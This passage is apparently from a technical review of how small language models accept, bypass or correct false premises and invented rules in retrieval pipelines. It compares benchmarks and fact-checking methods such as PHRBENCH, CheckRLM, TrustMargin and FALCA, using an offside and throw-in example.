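Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by hand. Fabricated information made up 25.2% of those without context and 29.7% of those with it. The paper describes this as an increase in hallucinations, which would be evidence against the idea that retrieval prevents them.

But these are shares of the flawed steps, and the number of flawed steps probably fell. Suppose the models wrote 1,000 steps in each condition, of which 400 were flawed without context and 300 with it. Hallucinations would then fall from 101 (25.2% of 400) to 89 (29.7% of 300), even though their share of the flawed steps rose. Hallucinations become rarer if context removes more than about 15% of the flawed steps. Advani does not report the totals needed to check whether it did.

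The difference may not be real. If the 1,000 steps were divided evenly among the four conditions, each percentage is based on about 250 steps, and chance could easily produce a gap of 4.5 points. The category for calculation errors also included facts that the model had applied wrongly, which makes the difference harder to interpret.

### False premises planted in the prompt

*PHRBENCH* (2026), unlike Pandey and Advani, gave the models false premises. GPT-4o wrote one true statement and several false ones for each of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. One question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. One false statement written for it is that branching strengthens the forces between alcohol molecules and so raises the boiling point. *PHRBENCH* put one statement before the question and collected ten responses from each of 18 models.

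They then sorted the responses by how the model treated the false statement. The model could accept the statement and reason from it, bypass it by answering without using or disputing it, or correct it explicitly and reason from the correction. These labels don't depend on whether the final answer was right. A language model assigned most of the labels, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 95% of those they checked.

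The table shows the results for several models, in per cent. The last column is the loss of accuracy divided by the accuracy after a true statement.

| Model | Accept | Bypass | Correct | Accuracy after true statement | Accuracy after false statement | Loss in points | Loss in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 68.9 | 6.1 | 31.2 | 29.5 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 46.4 | 12.9 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 2.3 | 7% |
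| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 60.3 | 7.6 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 28.0 | 12.4 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.3 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 52.2 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 46.0 | 43.8 | 2.2 | 5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19.6 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1 | 55.2 | 3.7 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 16.9 | 27% |

Small models seldom corrected the statement. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 6% of its responses, and even that figure is uncertain because about 5% of the labels were wrong. Qwen3-8B corrected it in 26%, so size is not the only factor.

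Acceptance did not change steadily with model size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was 32% at 1.5 billion parameters, 60% at 7 billion (the highest of all 18 models) and 39% at 72 billion. Perhaps the 1.5B model often failed to connect the statement with the question, the 7B model made the connection, and the 72B model more often had the knowledge to reject the statement. If so, replacing a very small model with a 7B one could make a pipeline more likely to accept an invented rule.

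GLM-4-9B bypassed the false statement in 78% of its responses and still lost nearly a third of its accuracy. The statement may have influenced answers in which the model never mentioned it, and a reader of the reasoning could not detect that influence.

### Do stronger models suffer more?

The researchers conclude that false context harms stronger models more, and call this a "strong-model trap". The Qwen2.5 results support this conclusion when the loss is measured in percentage points, since it doubles from 4.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.0 at 72 billion.

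But the smallest model started with only 24.6 points. As a share of their starting scores, the 1.5B, 7B and 72B models lost 16%, 15% and 15%, so the trend disappears. It holds in two other families, where the proportional loss rises from 7% to 15% between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, and from 5% to 19% between Qwen3-8B and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Across all 18 models, the three largest proportional losses belong to GLM-4-9B, GPT-5.2 and Mistral 7B, two of which are small. A model's strength is therefore a poor predictor of how much a false premise will lower its score.

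The loss in points shows how many more users will get a wrong answer. The proportional loss is better for comparing how easily models are misled, because it shows how likely a false premise is to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The statements most like an invented rule were those that contradicted an established principle. In the three sciences, they lowered the models' scores by 7.4 points on average, compared with 9.4 for statements that were wrong for the particular case and 1.8 for discredited theories such as the ether. These drops can't be compared directly, because the questions differed in difficulty. After a true statement, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.2% on the questions for contradicted principles, 32.4% on those for statements wrong for the particular case and 64.5% on those for discredited theories.

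Some of the loss may come from missing a useful hint, because the comparison prompts contained a true statement rather than no statement at all. More importantly, no prompt contained a passage that refuted the false statement, so the models had to correct it from memory. *PHRBENCH* therefore measures the problem that retrieval is meant to solve, but does not test whether retrieval works.

### What makes a false premise stick

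In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues named a related pattern, hallucination snowballing, in which a model makes an early false statement and then adds more false statements that fit it. *PHRBENCH* cites MMHalSnowball, a 2024 study of models that answer questions about images, in which earlier errors misled the models even though they still had the image as evidence.

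Whether a model uses contradicting evidence may depend on where the evidence appears and how often the model has repeated the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in correct solutions to math problems and had large models continue from there. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text. It recovered less often when the wrong number was the result of a calculation, with no correct version to copy, and least often when the researchers had repeated the wrong number later in the solution.

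This is a reason to put retrieved passages before the reasoning, where the model can refer back to them. It also suggests that an invented rule becomes harder to correct once it appears in three sub-questions and their queries. Both points are inferences from results on arithmetic in much larger models. Yee and colleagues also asked models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes". This helped GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus slightly and had no detectable effect on Llama 3 70B, which is consistent with Advani's poor results with self-critique.

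Worked examples make a false rule more persuasive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 prompts that each present a false rule with several examples of its use. In one prompt, a user claims that the net force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. After giving three examples, the user asks for the actual force on a 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3, or 8 newtons, but the user's rule gives 4 × 18 / 3, or 24.

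The researchers measured how often a model gave the real answer, counting only responses that matched one of the two answers. The rate was 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B, 24.1% for Qwen3-14B and 20.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the leading models they tested, reached only 55.1%. For the Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the rate by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing the statement of the rule raised it by 7.5.

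When a model applies an invented rule several times in its chain of thought, it starts to supply such examples itself. These figures may overstate the effect on an instruction-tuned model, because Li and colleagues used base versions of Qwen3, which are not trained to follow instructions and tend to continue whatever pattern they are given.

### Knowing that a statement is false

A model may also recognize that a premise is wrong without pointing it out. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside routine requests that specified a task, an output format and a limit on extra commentary. When the statements appeared alone, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 97.0% of them and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 96.3%. Inside requests, the two models corrected 52.3% and 50.7%, respectively. GPT-5.1's correction rate fell from 96.3%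 to 10.0%.

These drops probably overstate the effect of any single request. The researchers prepared up to ten requests for each statement and report how many attempts it took before a model went along with it, so one failure in ten may have been enough to count against the model. The requests also discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models were partly following instructions.

The result still matters for a pipeline, because almost every prompt in one looks like such a request. A system may ask a small model to answer a sub-question in one sentence, from the passages only, with no explanation. If the sub-question assumes that the throw-in rule has exceptions, that prompt leaves little room for an answer that rejects the assumption. A developer can at least change the prompt to allow a reply such as "the question assumes something the passages do not support".

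Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also adjust its internal states while it writes. Chen and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a statement and when it went along with one, then added that difference to the states during writing. In cases where Qwen3.5-9B had corrected nothing, this raised the correction rate to 58.2%. They did not test the method on premises that the model had invented.

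### Applying the right rule wrongly

A model that accepts the right rule may still apply it badly. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* with RuleWorld, a collection of made-up rules such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". A model can't recall these rules from memory, so it has to use the text.

With 100 rules in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 82% of the questions that needed a single rule. When each step built on the conclusion of the last, accuracy was 34–50% for two steps, 6–10% for three and 4–12% for four, depending on whether the rules were in plain English or logical notation. If each step had succeeded 82% of the time independently, accuracy over four steps would have been 0.82⁴, or 45%. The steeper fall is partly due to steps that needed more than one rule. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, the model answered none of the four-step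 questions correctly.

Some of this difficulty is in picking out the relevant rules. When Yu and colleagues gave three larger models only the rules they needed, accuracy was between 74% and 90%, well above the scores with 100 or 1,000 rules. They did not run that test on the 7B model, so it is unclear how well a small model applies a rule when it is given only the rules it needs.

The original offside question needs only the rule that a striker who receives the ball directly from a throw-in is exempt. If the throw instead reaches a team-mate who passes to the striker, the model has to determine that the exemption has ended, work out whether the striker was in an offside position, and find the consequence. A 7B model that reliably answers the first question could easily fail the second with the same passages. Retrieving the whole of Law 11 is right for showing that a rule doesn't exist, but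 for a question like this a developer may do better to give the model one step and one clause at a time.

### Choosing between memory and evidence

Retrieved passages correct some answers and spoil others, so a system could answer both with and without them and then choose between the two answers. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without further training or a second model. The model answers once from memory and once with 20 retrieved passages. The system then measures the probability the model assigns to each answer under three prompts: the question alone, the passages alone, and both together.

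Let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of an answer, with the prompt as a subscript. The score has two parts:

prior margin = ℓ_question(retrieved answer) − ℓ_question(memory answer)

binding margin = [ℓ_both − ℓ_passages](retrieved answer) − [ℓ_both − ℓ_passages](memory answer)

The prior margin shows how plausible the retrieved answer is to the model before it sees any evidence. The binding margin shows how much the question adds to the support from the passages. Subtracting the probability with the passages alone is useful because a name that appears often in the passages becomes more likely whatever the question is. The system chooses the retrieved answer if

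prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin > −1.5

and otherwise keeps the answer from memory.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 2WikiMultiHopQA and ComplexWebQuestions, two sets of questions that need several facts to answer. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches.

| Model | From memory | With passages | TrustMargin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.6 | 19.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.3 | 20.9 | 27.3 |
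| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 28.8 | 34.4 |

The results differ widely between the two datasets, which the averages don't show. For the 3B model, passages raised the score slightly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 17.9% to 18.8%, but lowered it on ComplexWebQuestions, from 30.6% to 23.0%. This agrees with Pandey's finding that retrieval can make a small model perform worse overall, and shows that the harm depends on the questions.

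TrustMargin chose the better answer in 60–66% of cases where the answer from memory was better and 67–78% of cases where the answer from the passages was better, which is well above chance but far from reliable. It chose the answer from the passages less often when the researchers replaced many of them with random ones, as it should.

The prior margin is a problem for invented rules because it protects a confident false belief in the same way that it protects a correct memory from bad passages. If a model is so sure of its offside rule that the prior margin for "the goal stands" is −2.5, the binding margin has to exceed 2.0 before the system accepts the answer that the Laws support. A developer can't simply leave the prior margin out, because removing it lowered overall scores more than removing the binding margin did. And if both answers rest on the invented rule, the system has no answer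 to choose that avoids it.

### Reconciling the results

Differences in the text given to the models may explain why the three main studies seem to disagree. Advani gave models the exact sentences that supported the answer, at least on HotpotQA, and their reasoning improved. Pandey gave them passages that often had little to do with the question, and they gained little. *PHRBENCH* provided no correct text, and small models rarely corrected a false statement by themselves. Together these results suggest that a small model can use a short passage well if it states the needed fact outright, and that passages which merely resemble the question may do more harm than good.

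None of the studies tested the most relevant case, in which a small model states a false premise and then reads a passage that refutes it. Sengupta and Wang's experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B guessed first and then searched, comes closest. As in Pandey's test, the model corrected few of its wrong answers and changed many right ones to wrong ones, although in both tests the search often missed the needed passage. A proper test would compare how the model responds to a passage known to refute the premise with how it responds to one on the same topic that does not.

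Until someone runs that test, there is more reason to expect retrieved text to correct one of the two invented football rules than the other. Small models seem able to use plain statements like the Law 11 exemption, but nothing in these experiments suggests that a small model will notice, unprompted, that Law 15 has no rule on consecutive throw-ins.

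## Checking each premise against sources

A developer can compare the reasoning with sources in a separate step instead of relying on the model to notice contradictions. A program extracts the factual claims from the reasoning, looks them up and changes any that the sources contradict. Self-critique usually made small models' reasoning worse in Advani's tests, but it added no outside text, as this kind of check does.

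The procedure has five steps:

1. List the factual claims in the latest part of the reasoning, wording each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. Search for each claim, and separately for the user's original question.
3. Judge whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. Rewrite the claims that the passages contradict.
5. Let the model continue from the corrected text.

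In the offside example, the first claim would be that offside applies to throw-ins in the attacking half. The search on the user's question is more likely than the other search to find the exemption in Law 11. If the checker corrects the claim before the model writes anything else, nothing in the reasoning would lead the model to generate questions about exceptions to the invented rule.

### How CheckRLM works

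*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) uses one model to reason and another to check. The reasoning model writes a paragraph and pauses. The checker receives the question and that paragraph, without the earlier reasoning, and lists the claims relevant to the question. The researchers chose paragraphs because checking every sentence would interrupt the reasoning model too often and break up its logic.

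The system then builds a set of queries from the question q and the claims c₁ to cₙ in paragraph t:

Qₜ = {q} ∪ {c₁, …, cₙ}

Each query returns three passages, so a paragraph with four claims yields up to 15, minus duplicates. The checker reads them and rewrites the paragraph with as few changes as possible. The reasoning model continues from the new version, and the cycle repeats up to ten times.

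Edits are small because extra material can disrupt reasoning that was going well. When the researchers also inserted a summary of the retrieved text, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 62.0% to 59.6% for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

One question was when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. Without retrieval, QwQ-32B named Jim Abrahams as the director and gave his date of birth. Checking the finished chain corrected the director to Melanie Mayron, but the passages had been retrieved for claims about Abrahams and did not include Mayron's date of birth, so the model guessed 1965. When the chain was checked after each paragraph, the checker supplied Mayron's name at the first check. The model then wrote a wrong date of birth for Mayron, the system searched for that claim, and the checker corrected it to 20 October 1952.

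The checker is supposed to correct errors without adding information, but in the first correction in this example it inserted Mayron's name. The model's reasoning had only mentioned the possibility that the director was someone like David Zucker, and neither of the extracted claims named a director. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the checker sometimes adds information. Some of CheckRLM's benefit may therefore come from a second model supplying facts, not from correcting false premises.

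### CheckRLM's scores

The researchers used HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, SimpleQA and IIRC, whose questions often need facts from linked Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average of exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, across all five sets. The score for the trained 14B checker was averaged from the published results.

| Method | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
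| No retrieval | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Plain RAG | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| RAT | 30.5 | not tested |
| Search-o1 | 41.5 | not tested |
| CheckRLM, 8B checker | 37.8 | not tested |
| CheckRLM, 14B checker | 40.5 | not tested |
| CheckRLM, 14B checker with preference training | 42.6 | not tested |
| CheckRLM, 32B checker | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| CheckRLM, 70B checker | 45.4 | 41.8 |

For QwQ-32B, CheckRLM beat Search-o1 by 3.9 points, but only with Llama 3.3 70B as the checker. With untrained checkers of 8 to 32 billion parameters, it scored below Search-o1, in which QwQ-32B condenses the documents itself. The RAT score is also uncertain because its citation points to an unrelated method for predicting clicks, presumably by mistake.

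With the 70B checker, Qwen3-8B, the only small reasoning model in the experiment, gained 15 points over plain RAG. Exact match rose from 6.0% to 24.0% on MuSiQue, where questions need several facts, but only from 23.0% to 28.6% on SimpleQA, where they mostly need one. This suggests that much of the gain came from searching several times. Without a run of Search-o1 on the same model, it is hard to tell how much the corrections added.

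With the 32B checker, Qwen3-8B also scored higher when the system checked each paragraph (36.4 on average) than when it checked only the finished chain (29.9). This agrees with the film example, in which a false premise had already determined what the system looked up.

These results are encouraging for someone who can call a large model over the internet, but less useful on a laptop, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter checker take about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. The researchers never paired Qwen3-8B with a checker of its own size.

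### Training the checker's preferences

Checkers sometimes extracted vague claims, missed errors or added unwanted comments. To reduce these problems, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model using pairs of better and worse outputs.

They took 2,500 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA training set and had the checker produce several claim lists and corrections for each paragraph. GPT-4o-mini picked the best and the worst. This gave 2,351 pairs for extracting claims and 2,960 for correcting them, and one model learned both jobs. For an input x with a better output y⁺ and a worse output y⁻, the loss is

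loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the weight of the comparison. The loss falls when the better output gains probability relative to the worse one.

With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, training the checker raised F1 from 65.5 to 71.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the source of the training questions. F1 rose by only 1.6 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. A developer who wants a checker for football rules would probably need training examples from rulebooks.

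### What happens when the sources are silent

CheckRLM's instructions are to leave a paragraph unchanged if the retrieved text is irrelevant. This is sensible for true claims that the collection doesn't cover, but it also preserves invented rules. If the model writes that no player may take two throw-ins in a row, no passage contradicts it, so the claim stays in the reasoning as though it had passed a check.

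Preference training could make this worse. GPT-4o-mini ranked the corrections under instructions to treat as worst any that included a remark such as "the retrieved documents do not contain related information". The checker therefore learns to leave out the remark that would show when the corpus has no relevant information.

The researchers discouraged such remarks because, when the checker added them to summaries, the reasoning model sometimes concluded that the problem was unsolvable and stopped. Stopping is always a mistake on a benchmark where every question has an answer, but it may be right in ordinary use, where the user may be asking about a rule that doesn't exist.

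Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *When the Chain Breaks*. Their tool, ReasonDiag, marks suspect sentences in a chain of thought for a person to inspect. It skips sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach", and searches the web for evidence on the rest. If the evidence is conflicting or absent, it flags the sentence as a factual error. It would probably flag the invented throw-in rule.

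ReasonDiag also translates each step into formal logic, uses a solver to test whether it follows from earlier steps, and flags the step if an assumption is missing. This could expose premises that the model never writes down. For example, "The striker was in an offside position, so the goal does not stand" follows only if offside applies to throw-ins. The solver could flag this gap even though the chain contains no false sentence about throw-ins to look up.

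ReasonDiag also raises many false alarms. The researchers tested it on 13 chains containing 1,171 checkable sentences labelled by hand. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, and 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. At those rates, for every ten errors, ReasonDiag would raise about eight correct flags and 18 false alarms, while the simple prompt would raise about seven correct flags and nine false alarms.

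ReasonDiag also used GPT-5, so the difference isn't due to a stronger model. But the scores combine factual and logical errors, and the two methods differ in several ways, so the scores don't show how many invented premises the tool caught by treating missing evidence as an error. Chen and colleagues attribute 44% of the false alarms to cases where a few wrongly flagged early steps caused later steps to be flagged.

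Some participants in the ReasonDiag study asked for separate labels for missing evidence and contradicting evidence. An automatic pipeline needs this distinction even more, because it might delete a true premise that was wrongly flagged, whereas a person can read the evidence and dismiss the flag.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a suitable set of verdicts: supports, refutes, not enough info and conflicting evidence. A claim counts as refuted only if some evidence contradicts it. Here, the false offside claim is refuted and the throw-in rule gets "not enough info". The developer can then keep unsupported rules out of the search plan without declaring them false.

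### When silence is evidence of absence

Sometimes "not enough info" is too cautious. If a train isn't in a station's complete timetable, it is reasonable to conclude that it doesn't stop there, whereas a train missing from a tourist leaflet that lists a few useful trains may well stop there.

Database researchers call the first approach a closed-world assumption, under which missing facts count as false, whereas an open-world assumption leaves them unknown. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. It points out that earlier work on retrieval mostly treats missing support as a reason to abstain and does not test when absence justifies answering "no".

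A short calculation shows why completeness matters. Let p be the probability, before searching, that a rule exists. Let c be the probability that the collection would contain the rule if it existed, and d the probability that the search and the checker would then find it. If they find nothing, the probability that the rule exists is

p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + 1 − p]

This assumes the checker never mistakes another rule for the one it is looking for. The table uses made-up values to compare three searches for a rule that has a 50% chance of existing.

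| Search | c | d | Chance that the rule exists if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole relevant section of a complete rulebook | 0.98 | 0.95 | 6% |
| A few retrieved fragments of the same rulebook | 0.98 | 0.50 | 34% |
| All of a general coaching guide | 0.20 | 0.95 | 45% |

A premise's absence from the sources is strong evidence against it only if the collection is complete for that kind of fact and the checker reads all of the relevant part. CheckRLM retrieves three passages per query, so it doesn't meet the second requirement even when the collection is a complete rulebook.

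The source's scope must also match the premise's. The current Laws of the Game are poor evidence about a rule in an old season, and a youth league may add its own rules. A medicine leaflet that lists common interactions does not establish that an unlisted combination is safe. Someone who knows the documents should record which topics each one covers completely, because a small model can't reliably infer this from a few fragments.

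For the consecutive throw-in rule, a system could therefore respond to "not enough info" by fetching the whole of Law 15 and checking directly whether it forbids a player from taking two throw-ins in a row. If the text is long, the system could check one clause at a time. This makes each judgment simple, but false alarms accumulate. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of clauses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 clauses is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The system needs to recheck any clause it flags.

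If no clause contains the rule and the document is complete, the system can replace the premise with a plain statement such as "Law 15 contains no rule against consecutive throw-ins." The reasoning model can reason from that statement, but a vague note that the search found nothing useful might cause it to stop without answering. If the document may be incomplete, the system should remove the rule from the plan and mention the uncertainty in the final answer. These remedies follow from how the methods work, but none of the studies discussed here tested them on small models.

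### Checking the question first

Other methods check premises at different points in the pipeline. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) checks the assumptions in the user's question before the model starts to answer. GPT-4o-mini first turns the question into a relation between two things, so a question about a film's Oscar nomination becomes Nominated(film, award), with the actual names filled in.

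The system searches a knowledge graph, which is a database of such relations. GPT-4o-mini then compares the result with the question. If they conflict, the system adds "Note: This question contains a false premise." to the question before passing it to the answering model.

The structured form reduced false alarms on FEVER, whose evidence is ordinary Wikipedia text. With an embedding search on the original wording, the system caught 96.1% of false claims but flagged 38.8% of true ones. With the structured form, it caught 94.1% and flagged 16.3%.

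The effect on small models' answers was modest. On yes-or-no questions about the arts, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 86.7% to 89.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87.6% to 89.5% for Mistral 7B. These percentages all fit a test of 105 questions, which would make each gain two or three questions.

Telling Qwen2.5-7B that every question might contain a false premise lowered its accuracy to 86.7%. Giving Mistral 7B the retrieved facts without a verdict lowered its accuracy to 71.4%. These larger differences suggest that small models benefit more from a specific verdict than from a general warning or the retrieved facts alone.

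Like any check on the question, this one misses premises that appear only during the reasoning, unless the developer also applies it to the model's sub-questions. It would work best for simple relations, because rules with conditions and exceptions are harder to express as a link between two things. The check also flags a question only when the evidence conflicts with it, so a sub-question about the consecutive throw-in rule would pass.

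### Checking before giving an answer

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer after drafting it. A model first breaks the retrieved passages into short facts relevant to the question, then drafts an answer and a brief explanation from those facts. Given a separate prompt, the model scores how well the facts support the draft, from 0 to 1. If the score is below a set threshold, it revises the answer. This takes three calls to the model, or four with a revision.

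Short facts are useful for rules because they separate a rule from its conditions and exceptions. Law 11 could become one statement about when a player commits an offside offence and another saying that receiving the ball directly from a throw-in is exempt. The exemption is then less likely to be overlooked at the end of a long passage.

All the tests used GPT-4o mini. PAVE raised accuracy from 62.4% to 95.1% on SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase in a given passage. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.3%, which could be due to chance. Scoring the draft without first extracting facts barely helped on either set.

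The SQuAD result probably overstates how much the check improves reasoning. In a sample of 100 questions, the median answer was 71 words long for the version with scoring alone and two words long for PAVE. PAVE corrected 23 of the other version's 25 errors and introduced one new error. Some of those corrections may mainly have replaced a long answer with a short one.

PAVE does not examine the reasoning that produced the search. If an invented offside rule had led the system to retrieve only passages on free kicks, those passages could support disallowing the goal, and the answer could score highly. Huang and colleagues warn that a high score reflects agreement with the retrieved evidence, which may be incomplete.

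### Asking the model to supply a missing premise

Abduction means inferring what would explain or complete the available evidence. Lin (2025), in *Abductive Inference in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses it when the retrieved passages are insufficient. The system asks the model, "What assumption would make reasoning possible?" and checks the suggestions for contradictions with the evidence and for support from further searches. Each suggested premise p gets a score based on the evidence E:

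score(p) = α × entail(E, p) + β × retrieve(p)

The first term measures how strongly the existing evidence implies the premise, and the second measures support from a new search. The weights α and β set their relative importance. The system adds the highest-scoring premise to the prompt, then answers the question.

This method is risky for rules that may not exist. It prompts for a premise on the assumption that one is missing, much like the instruction that encouraged inventions in *Phantom Guardrails*. The formula also has no minimum score, so if every candidate is invented, the highest-scoring one can still be selected. A corpus that doesn't mention the consecutive throw-in rule won't contradict it, and a careless checker could mistake similar real rules for support.

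The first term also has a problem, because a premise that the evidence already implies wasn't really missing. Lin's own example has the same problem. The missing premise is supposed to be "Socrates is mortal", but that is the conclusion that follows from "Socrates is a man" and "All men are mortal".

Lin reports that a 13-billion-parameter model's F1 on HotpotQA rose from 67.8 with ordinary RAG to 75.3. The evidence is thin because Lin mentions a test of each component but gives no figures for it, and the datasets in the results differ from those in the description of the experiment. A safer use of the idea would be to treat each suggestion as an open search question, as with the constraints listed before planning.

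### Searching for evidence against an assumption

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a search agent that looks for evidence against its own candidate answers. One copy of Qwen3.5-4B searches and proposes candidates. Other copies, called falsifiers, each try to refute one candidate, using a separate prompt and their own searches. They report to the searcher, which can drop a candidate or look for something else.

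The searcher's instructions come closer than the other methods to targeting invented premises. They include "Track assumptions you added that are not stated in the question" and direct the searcher to search against those assumptions before trusting them. The examples given are assumptions about a person's field, nationality or time period, but an invented offside rule would also count.

FALCA is also more careful than CheckRLM when the retrieved text doesn't address a claim. A falsifier returns "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". It returns "survive" only if it finds direct support for the main conditions in the question, even when nothing contradicts the answer. An answer based on the consecutive throw-in rule should therefore be marked "uncertain".

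In one example, the searcher was looking for an Indian sportsperson and proposed Joseph G Abraham, who fitted the clues about an award and a gold medal. The falsifier found that Abraham was born after Indian independence and had won the medal in Guangzhou, which is not a capital city. Both facts contradicted the question. The searcher then dropped Abraham and found the right person, Tulsidas Balaram.

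Adding falsifiers without special training raised the average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5. The score rose by 10.4 points on a test of collecting many facts but fell by 2.9 on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. After training that rewarded useful searches, including those that refuted a candidate, the system averaged 64.7, but only 52.8 when the researchers removed the falsifiers.

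This is good evidence that a 4B model can benefit from a second copy that looks for mistakes, at least after training. It is weaker evidence about invented rules, because the falsifiers try to refute candidate answers and the benchmarks don't count false premises. The system also needed many searches, about 64 on average, and relied on a 35-billion-parameter model to summarise web pages.

### Can a small model be the checker?

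A language model can be good at checking facts even when it is bad at writing them. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) tested FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, slightly too large to count as small here. Only 10.2% of the sentences it wrote in short paragraphs about people and things were factual, compared with 37.4% for GPT-3.5. But with ten retrieved passages, it correctly judged 93.8% of claims from FEVER, compared with 91.7% for GPT-3.5.

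Without passages as evidence, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 74.4%. A model with only 780 million parameters, trained on FEVER, reached 94.6% with passages, so a checker this small can be accurate if its training matches its task. Guan and colleagues recommend limiting irrelevant evidence and checking one sentence at a time. They also recommend rewriting sentences that depend on their context, such as "It also applies here", which gives a checker nothing definite to look up.

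*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) supports the same general conclusion. It describes a fact-checking system built around Qwen3-4B, with separate steps for planning searches, summarising web evidence and reaching a verdict. The system scored 76.4% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, and outperformed earlier systems that used Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. The systems differ in more than their models, so the result shows that careful design can make up for a smaller model, not that a 4B model is a better judge than a 70B one.

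Specialised subjects are harder for checkers. *FISCAL* (2025) tested checkers on financial claims, where guessing would be right about half the time. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.8% without extra training, and MiniCheck-7B, a model trained for general fact-checking, scored 71.7%. Further training on synthetic financial examples raised MiniCheck's score to 86.7%. On Fin-Fact, a separate financial set, the same training raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 62.6%. A developer should therefore test a checker on claims from the collection it will be used with, even if it does well on a similar one.

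Checking claims against long documents may also be difficult. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results from LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against a document. On its set of full-length news articles, the best score was 76.45, and the six systems with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9 and 67.8. A small checker may be unreliable when given an entire section of a rulebook at once.

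A checker can also ignore the evidence and answer from memory. According to *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), most studies only prompt general models to check facts, without training them to keep their verdicts consistent with the evidence. If the checker and the reasoning model have both learned the same false claim about offside, the checker could approve it from memory. One simple test is to remove the passages and see whether the verdict changes to "not enough info", as it should.

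Many compact checkers give only two verdicts. *ThinknCheck* (2026), for example, trains a small model to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no to whether a document supports a claim. Both invented football rules would get "no", although the Laws contradict only one of them. A developer could get around this by checking each claim and its opposite:

| Claim supported? | Opposite supported? | Verdict |
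|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supported |
| No | Yes | Contradicted |
| No | No | Not enough information |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence or a checking error |

This doubles the number of checks, and it depends on the model handling negation correctly.

CheckRLM gives the most direct evidence about a small checker inside a chain of thought. With Qwen3-8B checking QwQ-32B, the average score was 6.2 points above plain RAG, less than half the gain with the 70B checker. But CheckRLM's checker also has to extract claims and rewrite paragraphs, which may be harder than judging a single claim. A developer with only small models could use the checker just to judge claims, and have ordinary code replace a contradicted claim with the sentence from the source. This would also prevent the checker from adding made-up claims.

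## Training a small model to ask instead of invent

Prompts and checkers work around a model's tendencies without changing them. A team that can train the model can reward it for keeping to its sources, stopping when it lacks a fact, or requesting a fact it would otherwise make up. The training methods differ most in what they teach a model to do when the sources don't contain a fact it needs.

### Right answers, false steps

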